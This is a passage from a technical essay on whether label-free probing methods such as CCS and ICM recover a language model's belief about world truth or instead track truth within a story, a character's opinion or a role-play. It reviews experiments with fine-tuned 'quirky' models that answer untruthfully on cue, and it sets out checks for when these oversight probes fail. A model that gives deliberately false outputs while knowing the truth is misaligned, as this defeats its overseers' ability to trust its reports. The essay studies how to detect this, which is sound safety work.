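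On those questions, neither term of the loss can favour one standard unless the model encodes it more strongly than the other.

### An illustration with two kinds of truth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of direction depends on strength. Suppose the difference between the two halves of a pair has only two parts. One is $a\cdot t$ along one axis, where $t$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is the true answer in the world and $-1$ if it isn't. The other is $b\cdot s$ along a perpendicular axis, where $s$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is the true answer in the frame and $-1$ if it isn't. "Yes" is the true answer for half the claims by each standard, and $t$ and $s$ agree on 90% of claims.

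The average of $t\,s$ is then $0.9-0.1=0.8$. If the model encodes truth in the frame twice as strongly, with $a=1$ and $b=2$, the variances and covariance of the two parts are

$$\begin{pmatrix} a^2 & 0.8\,ab\\ 0.8\,ab & b^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.6\\ 1.6 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component of this matrix is about $(0.40,\,0.92)$. It lies about 67 degrees from the world-truth axis and accounts for 94% of the variance. Each claim's score along it is about

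$$0.40\,t+1.84\,s.$$

The part for the frame is always larger, so the sign of the score always matches $s$. Swapping the strengths, so that $a=2$ and $b=1$, gives $1.84\,t+0.40\,s$ and the opposite result:

| The answer "Yes" is | Score with the frame stronger | Score with the world stronger |
|---|---|---|
| true in both | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| true only in the frame | 1.44 | −1.44 |
| true only in the world | −1.44 | 1.44 |
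| false in both | −2.23 | −2.23 |

The search classifies 90% of all claims correctly by world truth when the frame is stronger, but none of the divergent ones. It classifies every claim correctly when the strengths are reversed.

The search is 90% accurate overall, but it gets every divergent claim wrong, and those are the claims that matter. If only 3% of claims were divergent, as in the earlier illustration of how often stories depart from fact, a search that always followed the frame would be 97% accurate. A researcher who tested it on a mixture of ordinary claims might conclude that it had found world truth with a few errors.

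In this example, the stronger feature determines every claim's label, even if it is only slightly stronger. But with $a=1$ and $b=1.1$, divergent claims score only about 0.16 in either direction, while other claims score about 1.49. In a real model, other variation in the activations could then push many divergent claims to the wrong side, so the results would look like a mixture of the two standards.

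The problem remains even if the researcher leaves divergent claims out of the search. If $t$ and $s$ always agree, the first principal component points along $(a,\,b)$, so the search finds a blend of the two features. When the researcher later applies this direction to divergent claims, the stronger feature again determines the labels. This result assumes that the model encodes truth in a frame even for ordinary claims, but it may not do so when the text has no frame. In that case $b$ would be close to zero, and the search would find world truth.

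The choice of questions can also change the strengths. If "Yes" were true in the world for 90% of the questions, subtracting the group averages would cut the variance of the world-truth part from $a^2$ to $0.36\,a^2$. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS and similar methods can do worse on such unbalanced sets, and notes that Burns and colleagues balanced all of theirs.

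A labelled probe could learn the world-truth axis exactly, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, if some of its training examples were divergent claims with world-truth labels.

### What CCS would do with the same example

Suppose that the two halves of each pair lie at $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. The probe's two probabilities then add up to 1 along any direction, so the consistency term is always zero. Only the confidence term is left to choose between directions. With $a=1$, $b=2$ and a $\theta$ of length 1, the loss is:

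| Direction of $\theta$ | CCS loss |
|---|---|
| World truth | 0.142 |
| Truth in the frame | 0.072 |
| First principal component | 0.066 |

CCS therefore also selects the stronger feature when $\theta$ has a fixed length. But training can make $\theta$ longer, which makes every answer more confident. With a length of 10, the loss along the world-truth axis falls to less than 0.0001. Once $\theta$ is long enough, all three directions have almost zero loss, and the direction training finds depends partly on where it started. This could explain why CCS sometimes finds different features from different random starting points.

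The method that looks for two tight groups would not solve this either. Every difference lies at exactly $+a$ or $-a$ along the world-truth axis and at exactly $+b$ or $-b$ along the frame axis, so both axes give two tight groups whatever the strengths are. Ignoring scale therefore removes the bias towards the stronger feature but gives no reason to prefer world truth.

### Questions that a story leaves open

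Questions that a story leaves open, such as whether Holmes's liver is average-sized, could in principle distinguish truth in the story from truth in the world. If a probe for truth in the story gave both answers a probability of 0, because neither is true there, its loss on this question would be 1. If it gave both 0.5, the loss would be 0.25. A probe for truth in the world would have a lower loss if it had a confident answer.

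The liver question doesn't clearly provide that advantage, because Holmes has no liver in the real world. If claims about him are false, "No" is the correct answer. If they are neither true nor false, a probe for truth in the world does no better than a probe for truth in the stories. The world probe would do worse on his address, which the stories state.

Questions that have an answer in the real world but not in the story are more useful, though there may be few of them. If, as Friend holds, everything really true is also true in a story unless the work excludes it, real-world answers carry over to the story by default. On Lewis's common-belief version, a story would leave open facts that its author's community didn't generally know, such as the melting point of an obscure compound. A search would need many such questions, and the model would have to know the answers.

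The penalty for questions the story leaves open would also be small at first. In the example with the stronger frame and a $\theta$ of length 1, about 40% of the questions would have to be open in the story but settled in the world before world truth had the lower CCS loss. With a longer $\theta$, the loss on settled questions shrinks towards zero for both features, so even a few questions left open by the story could give world truth the lower loss.

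But this works only if the activations for an open question have almost no component along the frame direction. Suppose that the two answers differ by a stray signal of 0.1, a twentieth of the usual amount, and lie on opposite sides of zero. When $\theta$ has a length of 100, the probe gives one answer a probability below 1% and the other above 99%. The loss is then about as low as it would be for a settled question. A model might also guess a likely answer, such as that a fictional detective has an average-sized liver.

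### A proof that any labelling will do

Several critics, including Levinstein and Herrmann, had already argued that CCS could find features other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added a proof that its loss can fit any set of answers. Their first theorem covers any rule $h$ that assigns each question 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give

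$$p(x^+)=h,\qquad p(x^-)=1-h.$$

The consistency term is $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2$, which is also zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and it gives the same answers as the rule $h$.

Their second theorem starts with any probe, even an imperfect one, and any chosen set of answers to the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, both of its probabilities $p$ are replaced with $1-p$, and the rest stay the same. This reverses the differing answers without changing the loss, at least in the symmetric version. So for any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives them and has the same loss as the original.

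The first theorem makes the same point as the earlier argument about $2^d$ directions, but without assuming that the model stores each fact along its own axis.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to express a given rule, and even if one can, training might not find it. When the activations have many more dimensions than there are training questions, a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers to those questions. But it can fit a rule's answers to new questions only if the model encodes something that corresponds to the rule. The theorems are therefore little help in predicting which features CCS will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

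### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They compared three methods that use no labels (CCS, the first principal component of the differences, and a method that divides the differences into two clusters) with a probe trained with labels. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

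In the first experiment, each contrast pair was about whether a film review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, using the same word for both halves of a pair. On Chinchilla, every label-free method's accuracy in classifying the review's sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Two of the methods sorted the pairs mainly by the added word, and many runs of CCS did so with 100% accuracy.

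It may seem odd that the added word has any effect, since both halves of a pair contain it and it should cancel out. Let $u$ be $+1$ if a text gives the answer "positive" and $-1$ if it gives "negative", and let $v$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". Suppose that the activation contains

$$g\,u+h\,v+k\,uv,$$

where $g$, $h$ and $k$ are now vectors. The difference between the two halves is $2g+2k\,v$. The part for the added word alone, $h\,v$, does cancel. Subtracting the averages removes $2g$, but $2k\,v$ remains, and its sign depends on the added word. The search can therefore find the word only because the model encodes how the word combines with the answer.

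Truth has the same form in these pairs. If $r$ is $+1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, the answer is correct when $u\,r=+1$. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (XOR means "one or the other, but not both"), one participant acknowledges this but suggests that truth might still be a basic feature of the model if it is very useful to compute. The same argument could apply to truth in a story, which helps predict the story's text, but it hardly applies to a combination of "positive" and "Banana".

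The effect wasn't universal. When Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice was more salient than the added word, so the principal-component method still did well. CCS found either the correct choice or the added word, depending on the run. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the added words, though some CCS runs still found them. On the topic task, every label-free method was near chance for T5-11B even though the labelled probe succeeded, which shows that a model can encode the right answer without making it salient.

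### A character's stated opinion

The second experiment replaced the added words with an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it states whether Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. It then asks, "What do you think?" The two halves of each pair answer this question.

All the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time, CCS did so consistently instead of finding different features in different runs. A plot of Chinchilla's activations showed two main groups, one for each opinion, with smaller groups inside them for the actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues found the problem in every layer they tested.

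Stating the opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-trained T5 required several repetitions, such as Alice adding that it's clearly positive. Training a model to follow instructions may therefore make the correct answer more salient, but a character's opinion can still outweigh it if repeated enough.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may not have found a representation of Alice's opinion. A feature for whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one attributed to Alice would produce the same results. The methods could also have found a feature for the expected answer, because the prompt says that everyone copies Alice, which makes the answer matching hers the most likely to come next.

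### A character's implied opinion

In the third experiment, the prompt does not state Alice's opinion about the text in question. The task is to choose the text's topic, such as a company, an animal or an album. The prompt contains three worked examples, in which Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, and an explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used the other half to fix the probe's sign, so they could see whether its answers reversed on companies.

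On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, though CCS did relatively well on other topics. The principal-component and clustering methods mostly gave the correct answers even about companies. In the terms of the illustration, this would mean that world truth was stronger than Alice's answers, and that CCS could still choose the weaker feature in some runs. But the activations also formed visible groups according to Alice's answers, which suggests that a modest change in the material could make the other methods mostly give Alice's answers instead.

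The other models gave different results. The instruction-trained T5 was highly accurate with and without the anti-capitalist prompt. In T5-11B, CCS scored only about 60% on texts that weren't about companies, with either prompt, and much higher on texts that were. Farquhar and colleagues think CCS had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company.

### Changes in wording

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the instructions given with questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. They did not deliberately add anything to compete with the truth. With the plain prompt, the label-free methods did poorly on Chinchilla. They did better, especially the principal-component and clustering methods, when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and "as a question about the real world". Attributing the answers to a Professor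 Smith who had received these instructions also helped. The differences between prompts were less systematic in the other two models, and most results for T5-11B were near chance.

Farquhar and colleagues call these changes irrelevant details of the prompt, and argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't be sensitive to them. But an instruction to answer about the real world is highly relevant to a model that tracks frames. It might make world truth more salient in the activations, as a larger value of $a$ does in the illustration. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the same prompt also includes instructions to research each answer carefully and to avoid common myths.

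The predictions of CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracies would. This supports the view that the contrast pairs matter more than the form of the loss, at least when the methods read the model's answer token. It also suggests that a new method built on the same pairs could make similar mistakes.

### From Alice's opinion to truth in a story

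Characters can be wrong about what is true in their own story. After Holmes fights Moriarty at the Reichenbach Falls, Watson believes that Holmes is dead, but later stories reveal that he survived. "Holmes died at the Reichenbach Falls" is therefore true according to Watson but false in the stories as a whole. Encoding both what Watson believes and what is true in the stories would help a model follow the plot.

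The theorems apply equally to both, since they cover any assignment of answers to questions. The experiments are weaker evidence about stories, because Alice's stated opinion is a single word that appears shortly before the answer and exactly matches one of the two options. A novel rarely presents its facts this way, so a feature that detects matching words would be much less useful there.

The experiment with Alice's implied opinion is a closer comparison, because the model has to predict what she would say. This also makes it closer to role-play than to a story told by a narrator. The experiment gave the weakest result, with about half of the CCS runs affected in one model and the other methods mostly correct.

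The correct answers in these experiments also depend on the text in the prompt, as many did in the original tests of CCS. The experiments therefore show that a character's answers can be more salient than a correct reading of a text, but they do not show whether a story can be more salient than a fact about the world the model learned in training.

Claims in stories also match the facts far more often than Alice's opinions did. She was wrong about half of the reviews, where her opinions were random, and half of the topic questions. This made it obvious when a method followed her opinions. A search that sorted claims by what is true in a novel could be right about most of them and appear to work, as it does in the illustration.

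*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), however, found that in the middle layers of its models, probes trained on truthful text without labels also worked on text where the models had learned to give untruthful answers. World truth can therefore be salient enough for a search without labels to find it even when a model's output is false.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist as methods improve. More consistency rules would exclude features such as the words "banana" and "shed", but a coherent character's beliefs would satisfy those rules too. Burns argues that a model has only a few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Their argument applies even more strongly to stories, which usually have to be coherent for readers to follow them.

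## Whether the search can be made to prefer world truth

A search without labels tends to find whichever truth-like feature the model encodes most strongly. Researchers have tried to make it favour world truth by rewording the prompt, processing the activations differently, combining many directions or adding some labelled facts. They mostly tested these methods against distractions such as a character's stated opinion, so how well each would work on stories is partly inference.

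### CCS after a role-play

Lampinen and colleagues repeated their role-play tests with CCS instead of a labelled probe. They ran CCS 100 times at the middle layer of Gemma 3, on the same questions as before, including the "opposite day" versions. They kept the 70 runs whose directions classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly, then applied those directions after the conversations about consciousness and chakras.

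With no conversation in the prompt, the directions usually did better than chance on questions about both topics. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance on those questions, much like the labelled probe. But they often fell below chance on general facts too.

The failure on general facts is harder to explain by role-play. Nothing in the chakra conversation contradicts the fact that sound can't cross a vacuum, and Gemma's answers to general questions stayed accurate. A direction that gets such questions wrong tracks neither world truth nor truth for the role. Some runs probably found a feature that matched the truth only in the kind of prompt used for training.

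The choice of which 30 runs to discard also depended on labels. Without them, one could only have guessed from the loss. Because Lampinen and colleagues searched outside the role-play and then applied the result inside it, the test doesn't show which direction CCS would find if every example came from inside the role-play.

### Professors, punctuation and politics

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. In one task, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer from a randomly chosen solution. In others, one randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

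The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when punctuation was added, and within 2 points when the tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model.

They also used political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When they asked the model whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When they asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, except some that combine many directions.

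The political result is probably a better guide than the professor result to how the search would handle stories. The professor's opinion is an answer placed in the prompt, whereas the model learned to recognise political leaning from its training text, as it would learn the facts of a famous story. But a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned enough to tell whether many of these statements are accurate. The search could then find political leaning because truth is weakly encoded for this material, and it might be more likely to find truth when a story contradicts facts that the model has learned well.

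### Naming the real world in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which standard to apply. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tested this on Mistral-7B with true and false claims, many designed to exploit common misconceptions. They used a plain prompt and two based on prompts from Farquhar and colleagues. One of these two included instructions to answer about the real world, and the other also attributed the answers to a professor.

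| Method | Plain prompt | Real-world instructions | Professor with those instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Labelled probe | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The labelled probe was equally accurate with every prompt, so the instructions probably added little information about truth to the activations. They seem to have made truth easier to find without labels, as this remedy requires.

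In Canavan and colleagues' political test, however, the prompt also named the right standard, factual correctness, and most methods did not track it. Naming the standard may therefore help when competing features are weak and fail when one is much more salient than truth.

One could add a prefix to each claim about a story to specify whether it describes the story or the real world. "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the real world, and "In the real world, Holmes lives in Baker Street" is not. Either prefix removes the ambiguity for a human reader, but no one seems to have tested whether adding one also changes which direction a label-free search finds.

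Long role-plays may be harder to override. The self-critical exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added to the chakra conversation only partly restored the margin on chakra questions. It also unexpectedly reduced the margin on general factual questions, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues mainly propose changing how the activations are centred. In the earlier example with "Banana" and "Shed", the activation contains $g\,u+h\,v+k\,uv$, where $u$ marks the answer and $v$ the added word. The two halves of a pair have opposite values of $u$ and the same $v$, so their average is $h\,v$, which depends only on the added word.

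Cluster normalisation groups the pairs by these averages, then centres the two answers separately within each group. Inside the "Banana" group, these terms contribute the same difference, $2g+2k$, to every pair, so centring removes it. The true and false halves of a pair have opposite values for truth, so truth cancels out of the average, can't influence the grouping, and therefore isn't removed by the centring.

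The method worked well against added words on Mistral-7B and gave mixed results against a character's stated opinion:

| Distraction and method | Usual centring | Within clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Added words, first principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, first principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

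Canavan and colleagues then tried it on maths problems with the professor's opinion added and found that it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the first principal component.

The method has a more basic problem with stories. Truth in the story, like truth in the world, takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair, so it cancels out of the average and centring doesn't remove it. Clustering might separate pairs about Holmes from pairs about London, but both kinds of truth would remain within the Holmes group, with the same relative strengths as before. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates.

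The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. If the model computed the answer before processing "Yes" or "No", both halves could encode that answer. Clustering on it would remove information about truth along with the distractions. Laurito and colleagues think the assumption holds in practice but say it needs more study.

They also tried to repeat the experiment in which Alice's anti-capitalism only implied her answers. They tested three models and couldn't reproduce the problem; CCS was highly accurate with the usual centring. This weakens the evidence that the search can find a character's unstated views instead of the truth. That experiment was the closest to role-play among Farquhar and colleagues' tests.

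### Combining many directions

Even if the strongest direction doesn't represent truth, a combination of many directions might. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading principal components of the differences between paired activations. In one version, they added the directions one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the current combination on at least half of the examples. This favours whatever most of the directions have in common.

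The other version weighted each direction by how well it sorted a separate set of easy, labelled facts. Its weight was proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}-0.5}{0.1}\right),$$

so a direction that sorts the easy facts perfectly gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of one that sorts them at chance level.

Combinations of principal components were the exception on the political statements, where they followed accuracy at least as closely as they followed political leaning. They didn't reliably solve the problem on other material. Rescaling the directions to equal variance made performance worse when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

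Adding directions together based on their agreement would do little to make the search prefer world truth over truth in a story. The two kinds of truth agree on most claims, so their directions reinforce each other when added. On claims where they differ, their contributions oppose each other, and the stronger one still determines the result.

Weighting directions by how well they sort easy facts could help, depending on how the model encodes frames. If the model computes truth in the story only when the text is about the story, the direction for story truth will sort ordinary facts at chance level and receive almost no weight. If that direction also covers ordinary facts, such as London being the capital, it will sort them perfectly and receive as much weight as the direction for world truth.

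### Anchoring on facts that people can label

One can also train a probe on easy labelled facts and apply it to harder material, instead of weighting existing directions. For the easy facts, Canavan and colleagues used statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection about which of two numbers is larger. Adding more of that collection made little difference in preliminary tests on the maths problems. They also trained probes on a weighted sum of the objective for the easy labelled facts and the CCS loss on the harder examples.

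Both kinds of probe still followed political leaning more than accuracy on the political statements. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on easy facts doesn't work very well if the harder material is different enough. Anchoring the probe on easy facts clearly succeeded in one case, on sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the anchored probe scored an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. But it scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

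Facts about numbers are a poor anchor against a story for a simple reason. In the earlier two-feature example, the probe's score for a claim is

$$a\theta_1t+b\theta_2s,$$

where $t$ and $s$ again stand for truth in the world and in the frame, $a$ and $b$ for their strengths, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the probe's weights on them. On ordinary facts $t=s$, so correct labels require only that $a\theta_1+b\theta_2>0$. A probe that follows only truth in the frame satisfies this just as well as one that follows only world truth.

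Labelled divergent claims add the requirement $a\theta_1-b\theta_2>0$. Together, the two conditions give

$$a\theta_1>|b\theta_2|,$$

so world truth has to outweigh truth in the frame. Such claims are easy to label, since anyone who knows the Holmes stories can supply dozens. This is the remedy best suited to stories, though no one seems to have combined it with a label-free search. The closest precedent is the labelled probe from von Klinski and colleagues, which worked better after they added examples where the answer conflicts with an instruction.

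A probe could still learn a narrower rule, such as reversing its answers whenever a sentence mentions Holmes, so researchers would have to test it on stories left out of the anchor.

### When a probe carries from one character to another

Models fine-tuned to respond differently to two characters' names offer a more controlled test. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob". The models answered correctly when it contained "Alice". A probe trained only on "Alice" prompts can then be tested on "Bob" prompts, where the model's output is wrong.

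Labelled probes carried over well, especially in the middle layers. The best one recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. At 100%, the probe would track the truth as well for Bob as for Alice. Later layers did worse, perhaps because activations there relate more to the answer the model is about to give.

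A label-free search on these models could use Alice's prompts alone or a mixture from both characters. Mixing in Bob's prompts adds his answers as a second consistent way to sort the examples, although a distraction that applies to only one character should matter less in a mixture.

These models differ from Gemma in the chakra conversation in ways that could make transfer easier. Bob's errors follow a fixed rule learned in fine-tuning, and the model may compute the right answer before altering it. In the chakra conversation, a character develops over many turns and makes its own claims about the world. A probe's success with Bob is therefore good evidence that a model can keep the truth available while giving wrong answers, but weaker evidence that it does so in an extended role-play.

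### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that doesn't look for a direction at all. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

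The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

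On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% after training on ICM's labels, compared with 92.0% after training on correct ones, while CCS reached 63.0%. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so the result suggests that ICM can label answers by whether they are true rather than by whether people often say them. But misconceptions about unrelated subjects don't form a single coherent account the way a novel does.

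An illustration with invented numbers shows why a novel could satisfy ICM. Suppose that ten claims are divergent, and that the model initially considers it equally likely that the labels follow the world or the story. Once it knows which standard applies, it gives the matching label a probability of 95%. The total log-probability of the ten labels is then:

| How the ten divergent claims are labelled | Total log-probability |
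|---|---|
| All by world truth | −0.5 |
| All by truth in the story | −0.5 |
| Five by each | −23.5 |

ICM scores labels that mix world truth and story truth much lower than labels that consistently follow either one, but it doesn't favour the world over the story. The penalty for contradictions doesn't help, because a consistent story has none. Even if the model initially assigns 99% probability to the labels following the world, nine labels that follow the story are enough to change its prediction for the tenth. If the world and the story differ on only one claim, that claim's label depends on the model's initial expectation.

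The closest evidence is in Mahbub, Pei and Feng's *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). They used ICM to infer how people of a given country or political party would answer survey questions, then put the inferred answers in a prompt as examples. Llama 3.1 70B then predicted national opinions on other questions with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Examples with equally accurate but less coherent answers did about eight points worse on both surveys.

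ICM can therefore recover many different viewpoints, depending on which one the researcher names. This counts against the idea that coherence alone leads to world truth, but it also suggests that naming the real world might steer the method toward it. The surveys measured opinions, however, and no one seems to have run ICM on claims whose truth differs between a story and the world. For Nigeria, Russia and political independents, examples from ICM gave no significant improvement over a prompt without examples, and Brazil's results got worse.

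Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better, but the prompt asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model judges poems. By the same reasoning, ICM should be unlikely to adopt the facts of an obscure story that the model barely knows, and the risk is greatest for famous stories, whose facts the model knows well.

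*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a related theoretical argument that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's predictions closely approximate the process that produced the data. For claims about Holmes, those predictions come largely from text written as if the stories were true.

Canavan and colleagues tested a method similar to ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples, guided by its previous labels. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. On the political statements, its labels matched political leaning more than accuracy, as did those of most other methods. On comments from news sites, it was the only method that didn't favour toxicity when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

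### Checking a label-free result

Whatever the method, its overall accuracy says little about which standard it follows. If a share $\delta$ of the test claims is divergent, then

$$\text{overall accuracy}=(1-\delta)A+\delta D,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on claims where the two standards agree and $D$ is the accuracy on divergent ones, both measured against world truth. The 97% accuracy in the earlier illustration combines $A=100\%$ with $D=0\%$, so a researcher should report $D$ separately. Fifty divergent claims give a standard error of at most about 7 points, which is enough to distinguish a method that follows the world from one that follows the story.

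The direction's sign should be chosen using ordinary claims and then kept fixed for the divergent ones. Reporting whichever sign scores better on a set of only divergent claims would turn a complete failure into a perfect score.

The claims on which the story and the world differ should include some that are true only in the story and some that are true only in the world, in both plain and negated forms. Otherwise, a method that labels every sentence about Holmes as false might appear to follow world truth.

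The next check is to repeat the test with different frames, presenting the same claims alone, after a story, during a role-play and after irrelevant text of the same length. Scoring the claims along a direction found without a frame shows whether the frame changes their scores, and repeating the search inside each frame shows whether it changes which direction the method finds. A result that holds for Holmes should also hold for stories that weren't used to choose the method.

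Varying the share of framed examples in the search gives a more sensitive test. Suppose, as an illustration, that the model encodes truth in the frame only for framed examples, and twice as strongly as world truth. As before, the two agree on 90% of framed claims. The first principal component then gives these scores to a divergent claim that is true only in the world:

| Share of framed examples in the search | Score |
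|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 25% | −0.71 |
| 50% | −1.26 |
| 100% | −1.44 |

The score changes sign when about 16% of the examples are framed. In general, with $\rho$ as the correlation between the two kinds of truth in framed examples, the change happens at a share of

$$p=\frac{1}{(1+\rho)(b/a)^2-\rho}.$$

The more strongly the model encodes the frame, the fewer framed examples it takes to change the result. If $b$ is less than $a$, the formula gives no share between 0% and 100%, so the search follows world truth for every mixture. A researcher who tests only one mixture could miss the change. The illustration also suggests that adding ordinary facts to the search is an easy remedy.

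Results on real data may be less neat. When Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training data, CCS and the principal-component method got worse if every solution was correct, as expected, since centring removes whatever all the examples have in common. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better if every solution was incorrect. An experiment that varies the share of framed claims should therefore hold the share of true claims fixed.

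Questions without an answer, such as the size of Holmes's liver, offer a further check because a good method should give them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths. This share is 50% if both kinds of claim have the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the value judgements all get middling scores. Every method without labels for the harder material had a share below 60%, even though some sorted the maths solutions well, so a confident score is poor evidence that a question has an answer.

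All of these checks use claims that people can label, but label-free methods are most useful where people can't. A method that passes the checks on claims about Holmes could still follow a standard other than world truth on a question beyond human knowledge. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure might go unnoticed until it does serious harm.
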